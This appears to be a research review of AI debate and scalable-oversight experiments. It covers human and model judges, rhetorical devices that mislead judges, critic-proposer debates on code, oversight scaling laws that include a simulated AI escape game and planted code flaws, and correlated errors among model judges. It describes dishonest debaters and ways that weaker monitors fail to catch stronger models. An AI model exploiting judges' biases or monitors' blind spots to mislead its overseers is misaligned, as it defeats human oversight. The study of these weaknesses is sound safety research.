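Judges in the reading experiments had no initial views about the stories. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started between 45% and 55% sure. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already have opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to relevant sources. Judges said whether a claim was true before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy.

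| Accuracy before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. After the sessions, mainstream judges did 15.2 points better with debate than with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues emphasise this figure as an improvement, but about half of the gap exists because consultancy made those judges worse. The corresponding gap for sceptics, 4.7 points, was not statistically significant.

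By the paper's counts, debate helped mainstream judges mainly by protecting those who were already right from being talked out of it. Judges gave up 13% of their right first answers in debate and 36% in consultancy. An opponent made almost no difference to judges who started out wrong, since they corrected 43% of their wrong first answers in debate and 42% in consultancy.

How much protection judges need depends on how often the consultant misleads them. Across both groups, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, they would have been as accurate as with debate when the consultant was right about 70% of the time.

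The two groups are also less different than they might seem, since sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges before any debate. A person's general view does not always lead them to the right answer on a specific claim. For example, someone who believes in masks may wrongly reject the claim that home-made cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. A judge's confidence in a mistaken belief is a better guide than their group to how firmly they held it. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence, but only 33% of those they had held with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of the high-confidence wrong answers, though the difference from debate could be due to chance.

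Judges remained overconfident after both debate and consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, so judges' probabilities after a debate were only slightly more informative than a constant 50%.

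The NeurIPS 2025 version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds an experiment in which people judge claims about climate change. Debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

### Correcting a wrong belief about technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues tested correction more directly. They chose ten technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of specific statements that fit them. For instance, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s,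 when in fact it banned such flights.

The researchers first asked each participant which general statement was true, and aimed for equal numbers of participants with right and wrong beliefs. The two groups were already fairly even, and where they were not, a program randomly removed responses from the larger one. The balance matters because a debate can correct wrong beliefs but also undermine right ones. If nearly everyone started out right, debate could lower accuracy much more than it could raise it.

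Participants then chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, but the main result comes from 92 of them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people changing from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In a separate group of 80, consultancy barely changed accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after) but raised average confidence from 57% to 73%.

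Balancing people's general beliefs did not balance their specific answers. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and below the score expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Some people who had guessed wrong may also have guessed again. The consultancy group was less balanced in its general beliefs, with 48 people holding the right one and 32 the wrong one. With so few people, chance could easily produce the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores.

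Still, debate did move people who had started out with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy on the specific statements went from 20% to 44%, while those with the right belief went from 62% to 70%. This is a better result for correction than the one Rahman and colleagues found, perhaps because few people have firm convictions about mirror life. But after reading a debate in which one side defended the truth throughout, most people with the wrong general belief still chose the wrong statement. (Neither group's change was significant on its own.)

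In another version, participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as participants who were asked about the debated statement itself, but not significantly more often than if they had guessed.

### Juries of people

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges would do better than one. After the experiments, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate but voted separately. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

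Most of that rise of nearly 20 points comes from the debate rather than the vote. In a largely overlapping sample, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. A simple majority vote added about one point to that, and weighting votes by confidence added four. As jury theory predicts when members share a mistake, even the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time in groups where most members had started with the wrong general belief, compared with 86% in groups where most had started with the right one.

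Letting people talk did not help either. Accuracy was 63.0% before group discussions and 62.2% after them, while confidence went up by five points.

### Model judges with borrowed beliefs

If models could imitate human judges with particular beliefs, developers could test debates cheaply before showing them to people. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge debates using personas that matched their participants' age, politics, education and beliefs about COVID-19. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

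Rahman and colleagues regard this as promising for supervision, but it is also evidence that the personas did not reproduce the people. The persona judges agreed with the corresponding human verdicts only 66% of the time, and two judges with these accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. A persona judge may therefore be more accurate because it does not share a person's mistakes, which makes it a poor way to find out which arguments would mislead that person.

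Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold particular beliefs and got mixed results. They told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. After debate, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for judges with the right belief and fell from 13% to 8% for those with the wrong one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the right belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the wrong one, as if the model gave some weight to whatever came last. Debate did help other models under the same instructions, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 50% to 60%.

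Without assigned beliefs, most of the models already knew the facts, so debate could add little and might introduce doubt. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The assigned beliefs are also an awkward test, because the instructions told a model both to answer from a given point of view and to abandon it if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept its wrong answer may have been following the first instruction.

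Panels of AI judges benefited more from variety than from size. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven different judges from 58% to 64%, but the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 51% to 48%. The varied panels mixed both models and personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

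### Rhetoric in detective stories

In the experiments so far, both debaters argued under the same instructions. Gefei Liu and colleagues, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave one side a rhetorical advantage. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had one model accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four devices:

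- framing the whole case around the facts that the side had presented first (anchoring)
- adding more words and detail than the argument needed
- using legal or forensic jargon
- relying on a logical fallacy, such as a false dilemma

The device helped the culprit's accuser in half of the rewritten debates and the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half. With one plain debate for each story, there were 68 debates in total. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and said who they thought the culprit was.

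Participants shifted towards the side with the device by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In the fitted model, people chose a given side 69% of the time when it had the device and 52% of the time when its opponent did, and the shift is half that difference. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own, so the study shows that the devices worked as a group but not which of them worked.

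The shift is probably larger than a typical attempt at rhetoric would produce, because of how the researchers chose the debates. They tried each rewritten debate on six models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away. Otherwise they generated another. But training also selects arguments that sway a judge, so the chosen debates are a plausible picture of what a trained debater might do.

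More importantly for debate, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged. The opponent was therefore answering the plain version of the argument and could not point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, even though an opponent's main role is to expose such tricks.

Noticing the device might have helped, since the 30% of participants who correctly identified the side with the device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants were not good at noticing, and nearly half of those who read a plain debate also reported bias in it. Familiarity with a device did not protect participants. Confidence is not a dependable way to choose which verdicts to trust. The most confident participants were right less than half the time, while in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who were at least 75% confident after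 a debate were right 74% of the time.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. However, each story kept the same order in every version, so some of this gap may be because two of the stories were harder than the other two.

Overall, participants named the culprit about 52% of the time, and they did no better in the plain debates. Nobody judged a case without a debate, so the study can't show whether debate made participants more or less accurate.

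### How debate can help and still reward rhetoric

These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time after plain debates, and a device makes them 8.6 percentage points more likely to side with the debater who uses it. They will be right about 69% of the time when the honest debater uses it and 51% when the dishonest one does. If both cases are equally common, average accuracy stays at 60%. An experiment that compares accuracy before and after debate could therefore find a real improvement without detecting the device's effect.

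In training, a debater that wins more often with jargon will learn to use jargon. The effect may cancel out if both sides benefit equally, but judges' accuracy will fall if jargon helps the side with the weaker case more. Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides use a device like jargon, or whether models discover such devices by themselves.

The biases differ too. A false belief about masks or supersonic aircraft concerns the subject of the debate, so an opponent can produce evidence against it. A tendency to trust long or technical arguments affects how the judge weighs evidence on any subject, so more evidence about the case does not address it. The opponent would have to show the judge that an argument's length or technicality is not a reason to trust it. Michael and colleagues found that the two biases can combine. In 29% of the failed human debates, the dishonest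 debater had played to a false intuition of the judge.

In all of these experiments, the researchers also knew the right answer and assigned a debater to defend it. A model in training has to find that answer itself. If both debaters share the judge's false belief, neither has a reason to challenge it. A similar case arose in the consultancies that Rahman and colleagues ran, when the consultant argued for the wrong answer that the judge already favoured. Only 19% of those judges ended up with the right answer, compared with 75% of judges who initially favoured a wrong answer that the consultant argued against.

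## Experiments in which weaker models judge debates

Most experiments on debate use models as judges, because people are slow and expensive. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls to compare debate, consultancy and unaided judging on nine sets of questions. With model judges, researchers can also choose how much weaker the judge is than the debaters and give the same transcript to a second judge. The weak judge stands in for a person supervising a more capable model.

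But a model judge does not necessarily make the mistakes a person would, as the experiments with personas showed. It has also learned from much the same text as the debaters, often by the same methods, so it may follow their arguments more easily than a person would, and it may miss the same errors they do. It may also favour models from its own family. Kenton and colleagues noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest. They speculate that this is a broader form of self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs.

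### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In the first experiment of this kind, in 2018, Irving and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels and used it as the judge. Two debaters, who could see the whole image, argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels. The judge was right 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels it saw, compared with 59.4% when the six were chosen at random.

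The debaters could see information the judge could not, as in the later reading experiments. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also helps when the judge has all the information but less skill than the debaters. They added questions on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, each with two possible answers and no hidden text. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant.

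Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task, but they seldom did better with debate than when answering alone. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. The weakest judge, an open model with seven billion parameters, did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which in this case was judging debates between copies of itself. When an article was hidden from the judge, giving the judge the article worked better than any debate about it.

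When the consultant chose its own answer, it convinced the judge about equally often whether that answer was right or wrong, so training the consultant on the judge's verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent argued against it, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic about debate, partly because developers mostly train models to answer questions and seldom to judge arguments. Training models to judge debates might help.

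### Measuring the reward for honesty

Accuracy can be a misleading way to compare oversight methods. Suppose a judge believes whatever a model tells it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be very accurate without supervising anything. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much a model gains by arguing for the truth:

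agent score difference = log p_true − log p_false

p_true is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after a model has argued for that one. They need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A judge that believes every argument scores zero, because it is persuaded as often by arguments for the wrong answer as by arguments for the right one.

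In one experiment, GPT-4o mini judged 100 school mathematics questions. The score was twice the gap between p_true and p_false, a version that avoids infinite values. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy only 0.28 to 0.37. In consultancy, the judge's confidence in the consultant's answer was therefore only 14 to 18 percentage points higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong. A single argument with no questions from the judge scored 1.23, which suggests that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to mislead.

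Debate beat the judge alone by much less than it beat consultancy, which again suggests that consultancy is a weak comparison. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. The experiment also assumes that a model told to argue for a wrong answer behaves much like one that is dishonest without being told to be.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found larger gains on tasks where the judge could see everything. They used 976 competitive programming problems, with solutions checked by hidden tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives examples of coloured grids and their transformed versions, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

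A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, assesses whether the solution is correct, and both then argue for their positions before a weaker judge, which rules on the solution. The comparison condition is consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Neither model has to argue against its own assessment, so consultancy is a fairer baseline here than in most earlier work. But the critic is not rewarded for winning, which makes this form of debate closer to AI critiques than to the contest Irving and colleagues proposed.

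Most proposed solutions were right, so a judge could score well by passing nearly all of them. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. For each of these two classes, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × correct verdicts on that class / (2 × correct verdicts on that class + all mistaken verdicts)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Their results for one pair of models, a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters judged by one with 35 billion, come to roughly the following for every 1,000 programs:

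| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs accepted | 702 | 703 |
| Right programs rejected | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 160 | 87 |
| Wrong programs rejected | 103 | 176 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In consultancy, the F1 score is 1,404 / (1,404 + 195), or 0.88, for right programs and 206 / (206 + 195), or 0.51, for wrong programs. The average of the two, the macro-F1, is 0.70. A judge that accepted all 1,000 programs would be 73.7% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 0.42.

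Debate hardly changed the judge's verdicts on correct programs, but it cut the number of incorrect programs the judge endorsed from 160 (61%) to 87 (33%). False endorsements are the errors that matter most if the verdicts are used as rewards.

### Three pairs that gained and two that did not

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, listed in the table with the debaters first and the judge second. The arrows run from consultancy to debate. The last column shows how often the judge's correct verdicts involved its own checking, such as tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule.

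| Pair | Change in macro-F1 (points) | False endorsements per 1,000 answers | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 160 → 87 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 183 → 83 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 277 → 185 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 135 → 135 | 82% → 31% |
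| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 133 → 149 | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the first pair depends on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues had told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. When they removed these and two related instructions, the judge did much better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so debate's gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points. The original instructions had apparently made the judge more likely to find fault with correct programs. In one debate under those instructions, it rejected a correct program because of a supposed bug that the previous line made impossible.

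Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain on code. A second consultant, with its own solution and defence, did not significantly help the judge in the larger Qwen pair and made the judge in the smaller pair worse.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just repeating it. A critic that is better at checking answers than at producing them is not enough, since all five pairs had one.

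One problem was to find a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5 (3 + 1 + 1), but the proposer's program also accepted 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and a trivial case, then judged the program correct. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, tried a new input and found the bug.

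The smaller gpt-oss model, from OpenAI, judged a similar criticism badly. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The critic named that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table of test cases, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

### What a critic no better than the judge can add

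In the two pairs without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gpt-oss critic accepted 173 wrong programs in every 1,000, while the judge accepted 130 when it saw the programs without any argument. The judge would therefore have accepted more wrong programs if it had followed the critic. After seeing the debate, the judge accepted 135, about as many as before.

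This fits the idea that a critic with the same limits as the judge gives the judge no useful information. But equal accuracy does not prove that two models miss the same things. If a judge and a critic each catch 60 of 100 wrong answers, the critic adds nothing when they catch the same 60, but together they catch about 84 when their errors are unrelated. A judge able to recognise good criticism could then gain a lot. In the example with the zero input, the critic identified something the judge had missed, but the judge still had to recognise that the criticism was sound, so shared blind spots cannot be the whole explanation.

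The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because both conditions failed in the same two pairs. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and that the pairs differ in overall ability. The puzzle results come from only 120 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the Claude pair runs from 6 to 26 points. For the two pairs without a gain, the data rule out only improvements larger than about three to five points. Claude Opus alone classified the judges' reasoning, with no human check, but a fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be an artefact.

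Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. A developer could therefore have obtained almost the same labels by using the critic's verdicts without the judge. The reason to keep a weaker judge is that developers may trust it more than the critic, but here the judge mostly adopted the critic's errors along with its knowledge. The Claude critic accepted about half of the wrong puzzle solutions, and the judge accepted 47% of them after the debate.

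Debate also helped less when the judge was stronger. Elasky and colleagues had the larger Qwen pair's debates judged by the same model as the debaters, which was already good at assessing programs alone. Debate improved on consultancy by only 3.3 points. With the simpler instructions, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Debate had mainly raised the weaker judge to the level that the stronger model reached without debate.

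All five pairs came from a single developer's models, so these experiments cannot show whether a critic from another developer would find different errors. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) used two expert models that argued only for answers they believed, and found that debate beat single experts on six tasks. The experts debate only when they disagree, so an error they share would never be debated.

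### One round of criticism

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, its verdicts matched those from the full debate 94–99% of the time in the three pairs that gained. Criticism and judging then cost between a quarter and a half as much as in the full debate. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three.

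The theory's proofs require each round to narrow the dispute to a smaller claim, as when Alice and Bob worked down to a single number. The models here wrote free-form speeches and could repeat or broaden their arguments, which may be why these results seem to conflict with the theory. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also saw no benefit from more turns, and suggest that their school mathematics problems may have been too simple to need them. Longer exchanges might be useful in training, which none of these experiments tested.

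A critic can also look harmful when the ground truth is faulty. In earlier experiments by the same group on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 programming tasks, the judge's measured false endorsement rate was 90% with debate and 30% when it saw only the solution. The group traced much of this to faulty tests. One task asked for a list of dates with both ends included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and the approval counted as an error. An automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

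### As the gap in capability grows

Developers will eventually need judges to supervise models much stronger than themselves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success changes as this gap widens. They measured capability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The chance that a player rated R_A beats one rated R_B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

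so a player rated 400 points higher should win ten games out of eleven. For general capability, they used ratings from a public website where people compare models' answers. They then had models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and fitted lines relating skill at each game to general capability.

In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and won by choosing the right answer. The others were Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden traitor), a search for deliberately planted flaws in code, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated rates of successful oversight were:

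| Game | Success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Planted code flaws | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games is not very impressive, because its estimated success rate is only 1.7 points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. An overseer acting at random would almost never win the other games. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

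The trend for debate was more encouraging in one respect, because on questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. With planted flaws, extra capability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers produced more flaws that worked, although those flaws were no harder to detect.

These percentages refer to oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Engels and colleagues chose the number of stages that gave the best chance of success and multiplied the chances for each stage. Five stages that each succeed 90% of the time would give 0.9⁵, or 59%. The percentages are extrapolations from the fitted lines, based on models that researchers had instructed to play the opponent, and the debate results rest on only 20 questions from each of four datasets.

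That multiplication treats the stages as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real stages may depend on one another, so errors could accumulate or partly cancel. If a model picked up a blind spot from its overseer and then oversaw the next model, the same error could pass through every later stage.

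## Measurements of how often models share the same errors

A second model adds less to oversight the more often it repeats the first one's mistakes. Their overall agreement rate does not measure this, because accurate models agree most of the time even if they share no blind spots.

### Agreement beyond chance

Take two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two models that are each right half the time would match on only 50%. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, takes out this chance level:

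k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is the share that their accuracies alone would produce. A k of 0 means the models' results overlap no more than they would by chance, and a k of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions.

Suppose both models are wrong on 6% of questions, as in the earlier example of a critic that shares the policy's blind spots. Each is then wrong alone on 4%, so both are right on 86% and their results match on 92%. This gives k = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. When two models have the same error rate e, k is also the ordinary correlation between their errors, and it tells us what share of one model's mistakes the other makes too:

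share repeated = e + k(1 − e)

Here that is 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.9, the same 60% as before.

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right, so two models that choose different wrong answers count as agreeing. It also ignores confidence. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix both problems. It keeps the formula for k but changes the two terms. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. For questions with m options, expected agreement becomes

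a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The division by m − 1 is there because two unrelated models that are both wrong would pick the same wrong option only that often.

Suppose that each question in the example has four options and the models are always fully confident. Expected agreement is then 81.3%. CAPA is 0.57 if the models always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, and 0.25 if they always choose different ones. Error consistency is 0.56 in both cases. Whether the models choose the same wrong option matters for oversight, because a critic that believes a different wrong answer will at least dispute the policy's answer.

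### Similar models as judges and teachers

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges give higher marks to models like themselves. They selected 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, choosing ones that also make sense without answer options. They used CAPA on the multiple-choice versions to measure how similar each model was to each judge. On the open versions, nine judges marked the answers of 39 models right or wrong without an answer key.

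Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

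Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who favour candidates with skills like their own. But the result can occur without favouritism, because a judge without an answer key will mark as correct a wrong answer that it would give itself, and models similar to the judge give more of those answers.

Student models also gained more from weaker supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own. In a version of Burns and colleagues' experiment, with 12 pairs of small open models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, students trained on their labels 82.5%, and students trained on ground truth 86.3%. Training on the supervisors' labels therefore recovered 46% of the gap between the supervisors and the students trained on ground truth.

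The supervisors were also right on some examples that even the students trained on ground truth got wrong. On those examples, the students trained on the supervisors' labels were right 42% of the time. A student that combined everything both models learned could reach at most 89.2% accuracy, and measured against that ceiling, training recovered only a third of the gap. These results are correlations, since nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

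### More accurate models, more similar mistakes

To see whether similarity changes with capability, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both test collections.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong on a multiple-choice question. They used results for 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard of open models and 71 models, many of them commercial, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The lower rows of the table show how much each factor added to agreement, in percentage points, with the others held fixed.

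| Agreement when both models are wrong | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average pair | 42% | 60% |
| If all wrong options were equally likely | 13% | 33% |
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | unknown |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than having the same developer for how often models shared errors. The developer's name can also be a poor guide to which models share errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

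The chance levels in the table are probably too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of mistaken answers go to one wrong option and 15% go to each of the other two, two models that choose their wrong answers independently will still agree on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, of the questions they both get wrong. An average of 60% is less striking compared with 54% than with 33%.

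### Shared difficulty

Differences in how hard questions are can also raise k, even when models have no shared blind spots. Suppose that two models always answer 80% of questions correctly and guess independently on the other 20%, with a 50% chance of being right. Each is 90% accurate. Both are wrong on a quarter of the hard questions, or 5% of the total, so k is 0.44.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with this in mind. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They used a formula from educational testing:

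P(right) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The paper then measured how correlated models' errors remained after allowing for these factors. Most of the excess correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

This is not conclusive, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model gives the same wrong answer to a question, the formula rates that question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared as they added models from other developers. They also proved that a flexible enough statistical model of questions and abilities can account for any pattern of shared errors. They could not determine whether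 the HELM models share errors beyond what difficulty explains. On the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their subject strengths, which is evidence of some shared error that difficulty does not explain.

One way to avoid this circularity is to measure difficulty by how much people disagree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this with 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people according to whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Nine models from seven families judged the same pairs, and their majority vote matched the human majority 72% of the time. If the models had erred independently at each level of difficulty, the figure would have been about 94%. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% when difficulty was divided into finer levels.

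All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In about half of the wrong votes on those items, the judge reported a contradiction where most people saw none, which looks more like a shared bias than guessing. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what models find hard, so some of the shared error it doesn't explain may still be due to difficulty.

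When a judge misses the policy's errors, the remedy depends on the cause. If only a few models make the error, replacing the judge can help. If the question is hard for every model, someone has to provide more evidence or true labels.

### The trend in newer models

Most of the models in the two 2025 studies are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of how well judges pick the better answer. Each was 91–93% accurate, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which means each judge would repeat about 60% of another's mistakes. Five small open models were less accurate, averaging 66%, but the correlation between their errors was also lower, at 0.20.

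Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, using the small models' results to decide which pairs were hard. After this adjustment, the correlations among leading models barely changed on RewardBench and fell slightly on a second dataset. However, small models may struggle with different pairs than large ones.

Mistakes in the reference labels are another possible cause. If the labels were wrong for 3% of pairs and all good judges gave the true answer on them, those pairs alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36 between judges that score 92% and otherwise err independently. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among open models, but those models make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect on it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) audited the reference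 answers in its own data, where 15 small models estimated quantities. The audit flagged 5.5% of the answers, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. The models' errors were still strongly correlated, at 0.6 or more.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, found the same trend among copies of a single model, up to Claude Opus 5.5. Three copies read a transcript of the card game Hanabi, and each inferred which of two conventions a teammate used for hints. When the transcript contained evidence, a single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, compared with 11% for Opus 5.5. All three copies were wrong 16% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus 5.5, whereas independent errors would have produced rates of 3.4% and 0.15%. Opus 5.5 therefore made fewer joint mistakes, but all three copies shared most of those that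 remained. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a teammate, three others did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Letting Opus 5.5 reason for 13 times as long did not help.

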